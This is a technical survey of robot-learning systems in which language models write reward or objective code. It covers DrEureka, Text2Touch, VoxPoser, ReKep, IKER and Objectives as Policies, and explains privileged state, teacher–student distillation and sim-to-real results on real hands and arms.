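The settings that GPT-4 could vary were almost all physical, such as friction, bounciness, mass, motor strength, joint damping, pushes and gravity. None of the three lists includes sensor noise, camera delay or errors in an object's position. The closest setting is a motor offset in the yoga ball task, which GPT-4 describes as an imperfection in the motors. The training code that DrEureka builds on may add a fixed amount of sensor noise, but Ma and colleagues do not mention any, and GPT-4 could not adjust it.

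P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ after action a, and O(o | s) is the probability that the sensors return observation o in state s. Varying the friction or the mass changes P, whereas a camera that places a cube 2 centimetres too far left is an error in O. If a policy receives the cube's position and only P varies during training, that position is always correct, so nothing in training teaches the policy to allow for errors in it.

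Other projects treat the two separately. *SENSE-STEP* (2026), which uses a soft four-legged robot, varies masses, joint stiffness and the force of the robot's suction cups. It also adds noise to the simulated measurements of ground force, body angle and rotation speed.

The omission probably did little harm in DrEureka's tests. Joint sensors are accurate, and they are built into the robot, so nothing can obstruct them.

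### The same two robots with objects they have to see

DrEureka is good evidence that a reward can use hidden state, even an object's position, and still train a policy that works on hardware. It is much weaker evidence about tasks where the robot has to find the object. Both of its robots have been used for such tasks, but only with a lot of extra equipment and training.

Ma and colleagues adapted their yoga ball simulation from DribbleBot, in which a Go1 dribbles a small football. The football rolls away from the robot, so its position cannot be worked out from the joint angles, and the policy takes that position as an input. For DribbleBot, Ji and colleagues mounted two wide-angle cameras and retrained an object detector on 254 hand-labelled images. During training, they added noise to the ball's position, delayed it as a real camera would, and sometimes moved the ball suddenly to imitate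 a kick or a moment out of view.

The software estimates the ball's distance from its apparent size. If the detector's outline of a ball 1 metre away is 10% too small, the estimate is 11 centimetres too far, which is more than the ball's radius. The complete system succeeded in all four of its attempts on tile, grass and sand. Ji and colleagues found that retraining the detector was critical, but bright sunlight could still confuse it.

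The LEAP hand needs a camera when the cube has to reach a particular orientation. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) describes a policy for this task that gets the cube's pose from a camera and a trained detector. Its training varied the cube's mass and friction, as DrEureka's did, but also included sensor noise and pose estimates that became noisier during training. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) used printed AprilTag markers to track the cube in a LEAP hand. The best method averaged 2.0 consecutive successful reorientations before the cube fell, with results ranging from 0 to 6 over 10 trials. The trials do not show how many drops came from bad pose estimates and how many from the fingers.

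DrEureka's second and third stages could also handle measurement errors. An engineer could add the size of the pose error and the camera delay to the list of settings, test how much of each the first policy tolerates, and have GPT-4 choose ranges for training. Ma and colleagues did not try this, and they name the lack of visual input as a limitation.

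## Text2Touch: from exact object pose in training to touch on the robot

DrEureka's robot hand turned a cube about one axis using only its joint angles. In September 2025, Harrison Field and colleagues at the University of Bristol published *Text2Touch*, which applies rewards written by language models to a harder version of this task. A four-fingered hand holds an object in its fingertips, with nothing underneath, and must keep turning it about a chosen axis. The policy on the real hand uses joint data and fingertip touch sensors, but no camera. During training, the reward used the object's exact pose, as did a second policy that helped train the first.

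Yang, Lu and colleagues had already trained the same type of hand for this task in *AnyRotate* (2024), using a human-written reward. Field and colleagues replaced the reward and kept the rest of the training and transfer method, so the two rewards can be compared fairly directly.

In both projects, the simulator sets a target orientation a little further round the axis, then moves the target further each time the object gets close enough. Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the object's spin directly, but when the axis varied between trials, the policy mostly learned to hold the object still.

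### Two changes to Eureka's prompt

*Text2Touch* searches for a reward with Eureka's method, using five rounds of four programs each. Each program gets a short training run of 150 million simulation steps, and a fitness function counts how many targets the object reaches. The best program then gets a full run of 8 billion steps. On a desktop computer with one GPU, a search took about 24 hours and a full run about 12.

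The environment has over 70 variables. With Eureka's original prompt, the language models often wrote code with syntax errors or gave variables the wrong type. Field and colleagues therefore added a function header that lists every variable with its type, for example `obj_base_angvel: torch.Tensor` for the object's angular velocity.

The second change concerns the bonus for reaching a target. Eureka adds a fixed bonus B to whatever the generated program returns:

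R_total = R_LLM + B.

The size of R_LLM varies widely between programs, so a fixed bonus can be far too small. For example, a program might give 2 points per step when the object is close to its target and 1 point when the target has just moved on. Holding the object just short of the target then scores about 1,200 points in a trial of 600 steps. Rotating the object through five full turns, with targets 30 degrees apart, reaches 60 targets but averages only about 1.5 points per step, or 900 in total. A bonus of 1 point per target raises this to 960, which is still below the score for holding the object in place, while a bonus of 20 points raises it to 2,100.

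In Text2Touch, the success bonus and the penalty for dropping the object are variables that the reward code can multiply by any number. The prompt does not state the exact conditions for either, but it shows the line of code that computes both values, and names in that line, such as `success_tolerance`, suggest what the conditions are.

Field and colleagues tested both changes with five language models from 2024 and early 2025. They ran five searches for each combination of model and prompt, producing 100 programs per combination and 2,000 in total. The table gives the rotations per 30-second trial for the best program after full training.

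| Model | Original prompt | Full variable list only | Adjustable bonus and penalty only | Both changes | Solve rate with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 5.46 | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 5.48 | 31% |
| o3-mini | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 5.38 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 5.26 | 5.08 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.18 | 0.02 | 5.42 | 5.41 | 10% |

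No model succeeded without the adjustable bonus and penalty. Three models also needed the variable list, while DeepSeek-R1 and Llama did just as well without it. The DeepSeek program that Field and colleagues later tested on the real hand seems to come from a prompt without the list, because its score of 5.26 appears only in the column for that prompt.

The solve rate is the share of episodes with a task score above 1. It probably leaves out programs that crashed, since only 63% of GPT-4o's programs ran. For the other four models, a large majority of attempts failed even with both changes, so finding a good program still takes many attempts.

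### What the winning rewards use

This is a condensed version of DeepSeek-R1's best program:

```python
def compute_reward(...):
    gap    = mean(length(object_keypoints - goal_keypoints))
    angle  = rotation_between(object_rot, goal_rot)     # radians
    match  = exp(-5 * gap) + exp(-3.5 * angle)          # near the target

    grip   = 1.2 * tanh(6 * good_contacts / touching_tips)
    others = 0.015 * non_tip_contacts ** 1.2            # palm, finger sides

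    return 1.2 * match + grip - others + 35 * success_bonus
```

The keypoints are points around the object's centre that are fixed to the object, so they move and turn with it. The angle part of `match` is 0.16 when the object is 30 degrees from its target, and rises to 1 as the object reaches the target. The `grip` term encourages the hand to touch the object with the sensitive front of each fingertip.

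| Variable | Meaning | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| `object_keypoints`, `object_rot` | Where the object is and how it is turned | Unavailable without a camera |
| `goal_keypoints`, `goal_rot` | The current target | Unavailable, because the simulator moves the target according to the object's exact pose |
| `touching_tips` | Number of fingertips that touch the object | Measured by the touch sensors |
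| `good_contacts` | Number of fingertips that touch it at a suitable angle | Estimated from the touch sensors |
| `non_tip_contacts` | Contacts with the rest of the hand | Unavailable, because only the fingertips have sensors |
| `success_bonus` | Bonus for reaching the target | Unavailable, because it depends on the exact pose |

The best programs from GPT-4o and Gemini use much the same information: the object's position and orientation relative to the target, the fingertip contacts, the bonus and the penalty. None of these three programs uses the object's speed, its mass or the contact forces, although the human-written reward has terms for all of them.

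The success bonus counts as one variable but depends on a lot of exact state. The simulator compares every keypoint on the object with its target and returns the bonus only if the average distance is small enough. A reward program can therefore reward exact rotation without using the object's orientation anywhere else.

GPT-4o's program comes close to doing this by accident. Its orientation term is supposed to fall as the object turns away from the target, but the code takes the length of the whole quaternion that describes the difference in orientation. Such a quaternion always has length 1, so the term is about 0.015 at every angle. Nearly all of the incentive to turn the object therefore has to come from the success bonus, which the program multiplies by 25. The resulting policy still reached 5.46 rotations, which helps to explain why the adjustable bonus made such a difference.

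### Simulation results with exact state

Policies trained with the generated rewards turned objects faster than those trained with the human-written reward, but they failed sooner. The table covers policies that receive exact state and were tested in simulation.

| Reward | Rotations per trial, best run | Average of five runs | Seconds before the trial ended | Variables used | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
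| Human-written | 4.92 | 4.73 | 27.2 | 66 | 111 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 5.48 | 5.29 | 24.1 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 5.46 | 5.20 | 24.4 | 8 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 5.41 | 5.28 | 23.7 | 5 | 31 |
| o3-mini | 5.38 | 5.26 | 23.9 | 6 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.26 | 5.12 | 22.9 | 12 | 43 |

The best generated reward led to 11% more rotations. Field and colleagues repeated the full training for each reward, and the averages are close to the best runs, so luck in a single run is unlikely to explain the gain. Three other models gave similar results, between 5.33 and 5.49 rotations.

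The difference in variables is smaller than the counts suggest. More than half of the inputs to the human-written program are weights, thresholds and on-off switches. The generated programs also contain such numbers, but as constants, which are not counted as variables. The human-written program has additional lines to count successes and determine when a trial ends. The generated programs are still much shorter, and a person can check one in a few minutes.

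### A teacher with exact state and a student with touch

A policy that needs the object's exact pose cannot run on this hand, so Field and colleagues used teacher–student distillation, in which a student policy limited to real sensor data learns to copy a teacher policy that had access to privileged state.

The teacher is the policy from the table above. Besides joint and touch data, it receives the object's position, orientation, angular velocity, mass, size and centre of mass, and the target orientation. It learns through reinforcement learning using the reward program.

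The student receives joint angles, recent commands, fingertip positions, touch data and the axis about which it should turn the object. In the version by Yang and colleagues, these inputs total 95 numbers per step, and the student receives the last 30 steps, or 1.5 seconds. It does not receive a target orientation, so nobody has to track the object on the real hand to decide when to change the target. Eureka's pen-spinning policy would have needed such tracking on a real hand.

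The student's training does not use the reward at all. At each step, the software compares the student's action with the teacher's action in the same situation and adjusts the student to reduce the difference. *Text2Touch* describes the loss, the quantity that this training minimises, as the mean squared distance between the two actions:

L(θ) = E[ ‖ π_θ(h) − a* ‖² ].

Here h is the student's recent sensor data, π_θ(h) is the student's action, θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the student's network, and a* is the teacher's action. Each action is a list of 16 small changes in angle, one per joint. If the teacher moves one joint by 0.02 radians and the student moves it by 0.015, that joint adds 0.005² = 0.000025 to the loss.

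The loss in AnyRotate has two parts:

L(θ) = ‖ z − z* ‖² − log π_θ(a* | h).

The teacher compresses its privileged information into a short list of numbers, z*. The student has to produce the same list, z, from its sensor history, so it learns to infer facts such as the object's weight from how the fingers move and what they touch. The second part of the loss is smaller when the student gives the teacher's action a higher probability. Field and colleagues write in their appendix that their pipeline is exactly AnyRotate's, so the simpler formula may be a summary of this one. The difference matters little here, because the student's action follows a normal distribution, and the centre that makes the teacher's actions most probable is their average, as with squared error.

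Copying is much quicker than learning from a reward. The student trained for 600 million steps, compared with 8 billion for the teacher.

### The student averages what it cannot tell apart

The weakness of this method appears when the teacher acts on information that the student lacks. Suppose an object begins to slip to the left in half of the trials and to the right in the other half, and the student's sensor data is identical in both cases. The teacher, which has the exact pose, moves a finger by −0.02 radians in the first case and +0.02 in the second. If the student moves the finger by x, its average loss is

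½ (x + 0.02)² + ½ (x − 0.02)² = x² + 0.0004.

The loss is smallest at x = 0. The student therefore keeps the finger still, which the teacher never does, and the object slips in every trial. More training data would not help, because keeping the finger still already minimizes the loss.

Suppose that a tighter grip would save the object 80% of the time, whichever way it slips. A policy trained directly on the reward could learn to grip tighter, because this gets more reward on average than guessing left or right, which works half the time. The teacher always moves the finger the correct way and succeeds every time, so it never demonstrates the tighter grip, and the student has no example to copy.

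*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls the difference between the two policies the imitation gap and traces it to this kind of averaging. According to *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025), such a student can be "strictly suboptimal", meaning worse than another policy with the same sensor data. The problem comes from giving hidden state to the policy that the student copies. A reward that uses hidden state does not cause it by itself, because the learning algorithm averages rewards rather than actions.

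Yang and colleagues had a similar problem. Their student could not reach the targets as accurately as the teacher, and after missing one it entered situations unlike its training data. They relaxed the accuracy required before the target moves on. In simulation, the student completed 0.75 rotations per trial with the teacher's tolerance of 0.15, 1.36 with a tolerance of 0.20, and 1.77 with 0.25. A looser tolerance probably helps because the teacher no longer has to make the small final corrections that depend on the exact pose. Text2Touch uses the same values, 0.15 for the teacher and 0.25 for the student.

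Researchers have proposed more general remedies. A common one, according to *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026), is to continue training the student with reinforcement learning after it has copied the teacher. Others change the teacher. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) subtracts a penalty from the teacher's reward when its actions differ from what the student would do. In the slipping example, a large enough penalty would make the tighter grip the better choice for the teacher too. *RAIL* (2026) goes further and limits the teacher to information that the student could recover from its own sensor data, which makes the teacher easier to copy but gives up some of the advantage of training it with exact state.

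### Giving exact state only to the critic

Asymmetric actor-critic training avoids the copying step altogether. It trains a single policy, the actor, on real sensor data from the start, and gives the exact state only to the critic, the network that predicts future reward. In *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, the critic Q learns by reducing the error

( Q(s, a) − [ r + γ Q(s′, π(o′)) ] )²,

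where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and π(o′) is the actor's choice from the next camera image. The actor then changes its actions to raise Q(s, π(o)). After training, engineers discard the critic and keep the actor.

In the slipping example, suppose the reward is 1 if the object stays in the hand and 0 if it falls. The critic's value for moving the finger left is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. The actor has the same sensor data in both states, so it can only improve the average value across them. The average is 0.5 for moving the finger in either direction, 0 for keeping it still, and 0.8 for tightening the grip, so the actor learns to tighten its grip.

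A touch policy needs memory because one moment of contact gives little information about an object. Its critic would therefore need the sensor history as well as the state to avoid the bias that Baisero and Amato identified.

This method is slower than training a student, because the actor has to discover good actions by trial and error from limited sensor data, while a student gets a correct example at every step. The 2017 paper describes training on images as hard because they contain so many numbers and leave out part of the state. With its solution, a real Fetch robot arm picked up, pushed and moved a block without any real-world training data. The researchers varied the textures, lighting and camera position in the simulator so that the policy would work on real images.

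Either method could use the reward programs from Text2Touch unchanged. Field and colleagues tested only distillation, so there is no direct comparison for this task.

### How the real fingertips supply touch

The real hand is an Allegro Hand with 16 joints. Each fingertip has a soft skin with small pins on the inside. When the skin presses against something, the pins move, and a camera inside the fingertip records them. The touch data therefore starts as images, but nothing can block the camera's view.

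Yang and colleagues trained a separate network for each fingertip to turn these images into two contact angles and a force. To collect training data, they had a robot arm press each fingertip against a flat surface fitted with a force sensor, which gave 3,000 labelled images per fingertip. This is also state estimation, but only of the spot the finger is touching, which is easier than estimating the pose of the whole object.

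The simulated fingertips are rigid, so the software adjusts their data to resemble the real sensor's. It smooths the force over time, ignores contacts below 0.25 newtons and caps forces at 5 newtons. Training also adds random errors to the joint angles, contact angles and forces, whereas DrEureka varied mostly physical settings.

In tests on the real hand with the palm facing down, touch data helped AnyRotate most when turning objects about the x and y axes. Its policy with full touch data turned objects 1.33 times about the x axis and 0.79 times about the y axis, compared with 0.35 and 0.17 times for a policy with only joint data. About the z axis, the figures were 1.33 and 1.05. The x and y axes are harder because two fingers have to hold the object steady while the other two turn it.

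### Results on ten real objects

Field and colleagues first tested the students in simulation, on objects unlike those in training. With heavier objects, the three students they later chose for the real hand made between 3.32 and 3.38 rotations, compared with 2.94 for the student from the human-written reward. With new shapes, they made between 2.47 and 2.68, compared with 2.44.

The real-world tests used ten household objects weighing 10 to 89 grams, including a plastic lemon, a tin and a rubber duck. The hand turned them about three axes, with the palm up and with the palm down. A trial lasted up to 30 seconds and ended early if the object fell, got stuck or tilted too far from the chosen axis. Each entry gives the average number of rotations, then the average trial length in seconds.

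| Palm and axis | Human-written | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, z | 1.42 / 22.1 | 2.34 / 26.5 | 2.12 / 26.9 | 2.45 / 27.6 |
| Down, z | 0.96 / 17.2 | 1.67 / 23.1 | 1.19 / 19.0 | 1.00 / 23.1 |
| Up, y | 1.04 / 23.4 | 1.00 / 27.1 | 1.00 / 26.2 | 0.97 / 21.6 |
| Down, y | 0.67 / 24.0 | 0.46 / 16.9 | 0.61 / 27.5 | 1.78 / 27.7 |
| Up, x | 1.23 / 19.0 | 0.92 / 14.9 | 1.47 / 21.4 | 1.08 / 30.0 |
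| Down, x | 0.65 / 14.1 | 0.73 / 15.6 | 1.31 / 21.5 | 0.92 / 20.4 |
| Average | 0.99 / 20.0 | 1.18 / 20.7 | 1.28 / 23.8 | 1.37 / 25.1 |

The ranking from simulation held only in part on the real hand. All three generated rewards still beat the human-written one on average, but DeepSeek-R1's, which had scored lowest of the three in simulation, now scored highest, 38% above the human-written reward.

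That reversal depends on a single row. With the palm down, DeepSeek's policy made 1.78 rotations about the y axis, and the others made 0.46 to 0.67. Without this row, the averages are 1.42 for Gemini, 1.33 for GPT-4o and 1.28 for DeepSeek, the same order as in simulation. Field and colleagues give no measure of spread for these averages. In AnyRotate's similar tests, standard deviations ranged from about 0.2 to 0.7 rotations, so the order of the three generated rewards may well be due to chance.

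The stability ranking also changed. In simulation, the human-written reward led to the longest trials, but on the real hand it led to the shortest. Field and colleagues suggest that the faster policies had become very sensitive to small changes in contact. This sensitivity sometimes caused failures in simulation, where contacts between rigid bodies are abrupt, but the smoother signals from real sensors gave the policies time to detect a slip and adjust their grip. They did not test this hypothesis separately.

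AnyRotate's published results for the human-written reward are better than those Field and colleagues measured, which is another reason for caution about the comparison. Four of the six rows, both z rows and the palm-down rows for y and x, have counterparts in the earlier paper. Across these four, AnyRotate's policy averaged 1.26 rotations and 28.7 seconds, compared with 0.93 rotations and 19.4 seconds for the human-written reward in the new tests. The new tests used nine of the same ten objects and replaced a cube with a rubber duck. Neither paper explains the drop, but wear on the hand, a different training run or the duck's awkward shape could have contributed.

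Over the same four rows, DeepSeek's policy averaged 1.54 rotations, Gemini's 1.31 and GPT-4o's 1.30. Compared with the published figures, DeepSeek's advantage shrinks to about 22% and the other two are about 4% ahead. In this comparison, all three also lost the object or got stuck sooner than AnyRotate's policy, after 20.5 to 24.7 seconds on average. The policies trained with generated rewards turned real objects at least as far as the one trained with the human-written reward, but the claim that they also hold objects more securely depends on the weaker of the two sets of baseline results.

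## Objectives written over keypoints and poses that cameras supply

The rewards in Text2Touch could use an object's exact pose because they never ran on the real hand, but Field and colleagues had to train a second policy that works without that pose. Other groups have language models write objectives mainly in terms of things a camera can locate, such as the handle of a drawer or the toe of a shoe. Some of these systems plan while the robot moves, as Language to Rewards does, and others train a policy.

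### VoxPoser: a map of places to go and places to avoid

A Stanford group published an early system of this kind in July 2023, a month after Language to Rewards. In *VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 writes a Python program that calls an object detector and marks places in a three-dimensional map. A motion planner then steers the gripper towards some places and away from others. If the instruction is to open the top drawer and watch out for a vase, the program for reaching the handle looks roughly like this:

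```python
handle = detect("top drawer handle")
vase   = detect("vase")

attract = get_empty_affordance_map()      # 100 x 100 x 100 cells
attract[handle.position] = 1              # go to the handle

avoid = get_empty_avoidance_map()
set_voxel_by_radius(avoid, vase.position, radius_cm=10, value=1)

execute(gripper, attract, avoid)
```

The `detect` function works from camera images. OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector, draws a rectangle around the object, the Segment Anything Model outlines it, and a tracker follows the outline through the video. Depth images turn the outlined pixels into a point cloud, which gives the program the object's centre, the cells it fills and the average direction its surface faces. The program cannot use the object's mass or the forces on it, because no function returns them.

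At this stage, only one cell in a million attracts the gripper. The software therefore spreads the attraction across the map according to distance and blurs the area around the vase. The planner combines the two maps, with attraction counting twice as much as avoidance, and searches for a path. Other maps set the gripper's orientation, speed and opening. The robot moves to the first point on the path and plans again, five times a second. The same program runs again on the latest images each time, so GPT-4 doesn't have to write new code.

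Huang and colleagues tested VoxPoser on a real arm with two depth cameras. Across five tasks, including closing a drawer and sweeping up paper, it succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts. When people pushed the arm, moved objects or undid the robot's progress, it succeeded in 35 of 50. A version of Code as Policies, which calls simple ready-made movements, succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts without these disturbances and in none with them. Most of VoxPoser's errors came from perception. The detector was sensitive to where objects started, and it was worse at finding parts of objects than whole ones.

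A program can sometimes work out a value that no function returns. Language to Rewards could specify a half-open drawer directly, because its simulator stored how far the drawer was open. VoxPoser had no model of the drawer, so its program opened the drawer fully, recorded how far the handle had moved, and then closed it to the midpoint.

The maps describe where things should go but not how objects respond to being touched, and for most tasks the planner assumes that the scene stays still. In simulation, the generated paths alone opened a door in only 7% of attempts and a fridge in only 18%. After the system practiced for less than three minutes and learned a model of how the object reacts, the rates rose to 88% and 92%.

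### ReKep: relations between points

A map of places is awkward for describing how a teapot should tilt. *ReKep* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, replaces the map with keypoints, which are numbered points on the surfaces of objects. The image network DINOv2 converts each small patch of the picture into a list of numbers. Software then groups similar patches within each object's outline, and the centres of these groups become candidate keypoints. A depth camera gives their 3D positions.

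GPT-4o, a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images), receives the picture with the numbers drawn on it. It then writes constraints as Python functions that return zero or less when satisfied. To keep a teapot level to within a centimetre, for example, a function could return

f = | height of spout − height of handle | − 0.01.

If the spout is 3 centimetres lower than the handle, f is 0.02, which violates the constraint. A tracker follows the points while a solver searches, about 10 times a second, for gripper movements that satisfy the constraints.

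ReKep needs no model of the objects and can fold clothes, which have no single pose. On seven real-world tasks, it succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts, compared with 7 for VoxPoser. With constraints written by people, the same system succeeded in 48 of 70, so better code alone would still leave many failures. Huang and colleagues found that the point tracker caused the largest share of ReKep's errors, because other objects often blocked the camera's view of the points.

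### Rebuilding a real scene to train a policy

*A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation* (Patel, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes IKER (Iterative Keypoint Reward), a system that uses keypoints to train policies. IKER copies a real scene into a simulator, trains a policy there and runs it on the real arm.

1. People film each object while moving it so that the camera sees every side. A program called BundleSDF turns the video into a surface mesh, which the system can reuse in other scenes.
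2. FoundationPose, software that estimates the pose of an object from camera images and a mesh, finds where each object is. The system places the meshes at the same positions in the simulator. It builds the table and shelves from a point cloud.
3. Software puts keypoints at the ends of each movable object along its axes, and spreads others over fixed objects such as a shoe rack. It then draws their numbers on a picture from a camera on the robot's wrist.
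4. GPT-4o receives the picture and the instruction. It chooses an object to move, decides whether to grasp or push it, and writes code that calculates a target position for each of its keypoints.
5. A policy learns to move the keypoints to their targets in Isaac Gym, which takes about five minutes.
6. The real arm runs the policy, with FoundationPose supplying the object's pose. The system then takes a new picture, and GPT-4o plans the next step or declares the task complete.

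The keypoints therefore come from the scanned meshes, whereas ReKep finds its keypoints directly in the image. Keypoints from a mesh are easier to track. If the camera sees only the toe of a shoe, FoundationPose can still estimate the pose of the whole shoe, and the software can use that pose to calculate where the heel is. But the system can only move objects that someone has scanned.

### A reward made from target points

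Suppose the robot has to place a left shoe beside a right one. Keypoints 5 to 8 are on the left shoe and 9 to 12 on the right. A simplified version of GPT-4o's code would be:

```python
for left, right in [("5","9"), ("6","10"), ("7","11"), ("8","12")]:
    keypoints[left] = keypoints[right] + [0, 0.1, 0]   # 10 cm to the left
```

This code sets the goal but not the reward formula. Patel and colleagues use the same formula for every task:

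f = α₁ r_dist + α₂ r_dir + α₃ r_align + α₄ r_bonus + α₅ r_penalty

The α values are weights. The terms reward moving the gripper toward the object, moving the keypoints in the right direction, and having the keypoints close to their targets. The bonus is for keeping the keypoints close to their targets for some time. The penalty is for excessive movement or force and for dropping the object.

The real robot can calculate everything in this reward from its cameras and joint angles except force, which the simulator supplies during training. The policy's inputs are the poses of the gripper and the object, the object's keypoints and their targets. With four keypoints, that makes 38 numbers, none of which is a force or a speed. All 38 are exact in the simulator, so training with keypoints still uses exact state. But keypoints do prevent GPT-4o from writing a goal that depends on something the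 robot could never locate.

### Why points work better than angles

Keypoints also make the task easier for the model. The example code contains no angles, yet if the right shoe points diagonally across the table, the left shoe's targets line up in the same direction. A model that works with poses has to calculate the correct change in three angles.

For comparison, Patel and colleagues tested a version in which GPT-4o wrote target poses instead. They also had people write the targets for both versions. Each entry in the table gives the success rate in simulation, then the number of successes in 10 attempts on a real arm.

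| Task | People, points | People, poses | GPT-4o, points | GPT-4o, poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place a shoe on a rack | 95% / 8 | 94% / 9 | 78% / 7 | 35% / 3 |
| Push a shoe next to its pair | 87% / 7 | 85% / 7 | 72% / 6 | 29% / 2 |
| Push a book into position | 90% / 8 | 91% / 7 | 68% / 6 | 37% / 3 |
| Reposition a book on a shelf | 85% / 8 | 86% / 7 | 86% / 7 | 27% / 2 |

Keypoint targets and pose targets worked equally well when people wrote them. When GPT-4o wrote them, keypoint targets succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts on a real robot and pose targets in 10. The advantage of keypoints therefore comes from GPT-4o writing them correctly more often, and has little to do with how well the robot can learn from them.

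The test of success was fairly loose. An attempt counted if the keypoints were on average within 5 centimetres of their targets. A book with keypoints 10 centimetres from its centre could be in the right place but turned by 29 degrees and still pass.

Domain randomisation was important for transfer. Patel and colleagues varied the objects' size, mass and friction, their starting positions and the robot's grip. Without randomisation, the policy for pushing a shoe succeeded 92% of the time in simulation but in only 2 of 10 real attempts. With it, the policy succeeded 87% of the time in simulation and in 7 of 10 real attempts. The randomisation settings they list do not include errors in the pose the policy receives at each step, although they suspect such errors caused some of the failures without randomisation.

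Most of the remaining failures had other causes. The simulated arm grasped objects by a simple rule, while the real one used a grasp detector, AnyGrasp, so an object could sit differently in the real gripper than in simulation. GPT-4o also sometimes chose the wrong keypoints or used only one of the four on an object.

Errors add up when a task has several steps. In one test, the robot had to push a box aside on a rack and then place two shoes there, one after the other. IKER completed the first step in 8 of 10 attempts, the second in 5 and the third in 4. VoxPoser completed the same steps in 5, 1 and 0 attempts, even though Patel and colleagues gave it the true positions of the objects because its detector could not tell a left shoe from a right one.

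### Objectives as Policies: a planner with a model of each object

*Objectives as Policies* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) returns to planning while the robot moves. As in the 2023 system Language to Rewards, a model combines ready-made terms into an objective, and a planner simulates short futures in MuJoCo. But the simulated scene is much more detailed than the upright boxes of Language to Rewards, and the objective can change between stages of a task.

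SAM 3D, a reconstruction model, produces a mesh from a camera image and an outline of the object, so nobody has to scan it. Any6D uses depth data to correct the mesh's size and find its pose. A vision-language model estimates the object's density and friction from its appearance. Once the robot starts moving, FoundationPose keeps the poses up to date.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then writes a program that divides the task into stages. The model chooses from a library of 12 terms for distances, angles, contact and the gripper's opening. In one stage of putting a blackboard eraser on a box, for example, the robot has to bring the eraser to a point 4.65 centimetres above the centre of the box's top while holding it parallel to the box. The stage ends when the eraser is within 1 centimetre of that point and still in the gripper.

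As in Language to Rewards, each term has a residual r, which is zero when the term is satisfied. The cost during a movement is

c = √(1 + (r/s)²) − 1,

where s is a scale with the same units as r. If s is 5 centimetres, an error of 20 centimetres costs 3.1 and one of 40 centimetres costs 7.1. Language to Rewards squares the residual, so doubling the error would quadruple the penalty. With the newer formula, one large error is less likely to drown out the other terms. A separate cost for the end of each simulated future is zero once the residual is within the stage's threshold.

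The planner uses a method called model predictive path integral control (MPPI). It tries 1,000 random variations of the current plan, each 1.2 seconds long, and combines them in a weighted average. A plan with total cost J gets a weight proportional to

exp( −(J − J_min) / λ ),

where J_min is the lowest cost among the plans and λ controls how strongly the average favours the cheaper ones. If λ is 1 and three plans cost 2, 3 and 5, their weights are 70%, 26% and 4%. The robot executes the first 0.08 seconds of the result, and the planner starts again from the updated poses.

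### Rehearsing in the rebuilt scene

Before the real arm moves, the whole program runs in the simulated scene. If it fails, GPT-5.6 Sol receives six snapshots of the attempt, with object poses, contacts and residuals, and revises the program. In one case, the program's last stage still included a term for holding the eraser, so the robot never let go. The model eventually removed the term and added a stage for the eraser to settle, and the next attempt succeeded.

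This rehearsal uses exact state, as Eureka's search does, but the finished program also runs on the robot, where the poses are estimates.

Lu and colleagues compared their system with several others on four simulated tasks: putting the eraser on a box, tilting a cup, pushing a box directly and pushing it with the eraser.

| System | Successes in 40 attempts |
|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | 11 |
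| ReKep | 17 |
| CoRAL (reimplemented) | 31 |
| Objectives as Policies, no revisions | 26 |
| Objectives as Policies, up to two revisions | 36 |
| Objectives as Policies, up to five revisions | 39 |

ReKep succeeded in 15 of 20 attempts at the first two tasks but only 2 of 20 at the pushing tasks. Its planner assumes that keypoints on a grasped object move with the gripper and all others stay still, so it cannot predict that a pushed box will slide.

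Language to Rewards succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at placing the eraser. In *CoRAL* (Cicek, Er and Oguz, 2026), it succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts across two other pick-and-place tasks. The difference may arise because the eraser task requires the robot to hold the object and then release it, and the goals in a Language to Rewards program cannot change over time.

In CoRAL, the language model writes cost code without a fixed library, and it can revise the code and the estimates of mass and friction while the robot works. Lu and colleagues reimplemented CoRAL because its code was not fully available. Their reimplementation succeeded 31 times out of 40, more than their own system did without revisions. With up to two revisions, their own system succeeded 36 times, but that count includes tasks that succeeded only on the second or third try, and a difference of five in 40 could be chance.

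However, the fixed library clearly helped, since it leaves fewer ways to write a bad objective. When GPT-5.6 Sol had to write its own terms, with one chance to check its draft but no simulator feedback, first attempts succeeded in 14 of 40 cases, compared with 26 when it used the library.

### Tests on a real arm, and two kinds of failure

For the hardware test, Lu and colleagues chose five programs per task that had succeeded in simulation. They ran each program twice on a real arm, once after moving the objects slightly and once after moving them farther. The robot succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts (80%), which is compatible with a true rate between about 64% and 91%. It put the eraser on the box in 8 of 10 attempts, tilted the cup in 7, pushed the box directly in 8 and pushed it with the eraser in 9. Because the researchers left out programs that had failed in simulation, the 80% measures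 how well successful programs transfer to the real arm, not how often the whole system would complete a new task.

Most failures in the three gripping tasks came from poor grasps, which Lu and colleagues suspect were caused by wrong friction estimates. The planner predicted a firm grip on a 3D-printed cup, for example, but the real cup slipped. The system had to guess friction from an image, which is a perception problem in a broad sense, but one that better pose estimates would not have fixed. The simulator also treats every object as rigid, while real objects deform slightly when the gripper closes.

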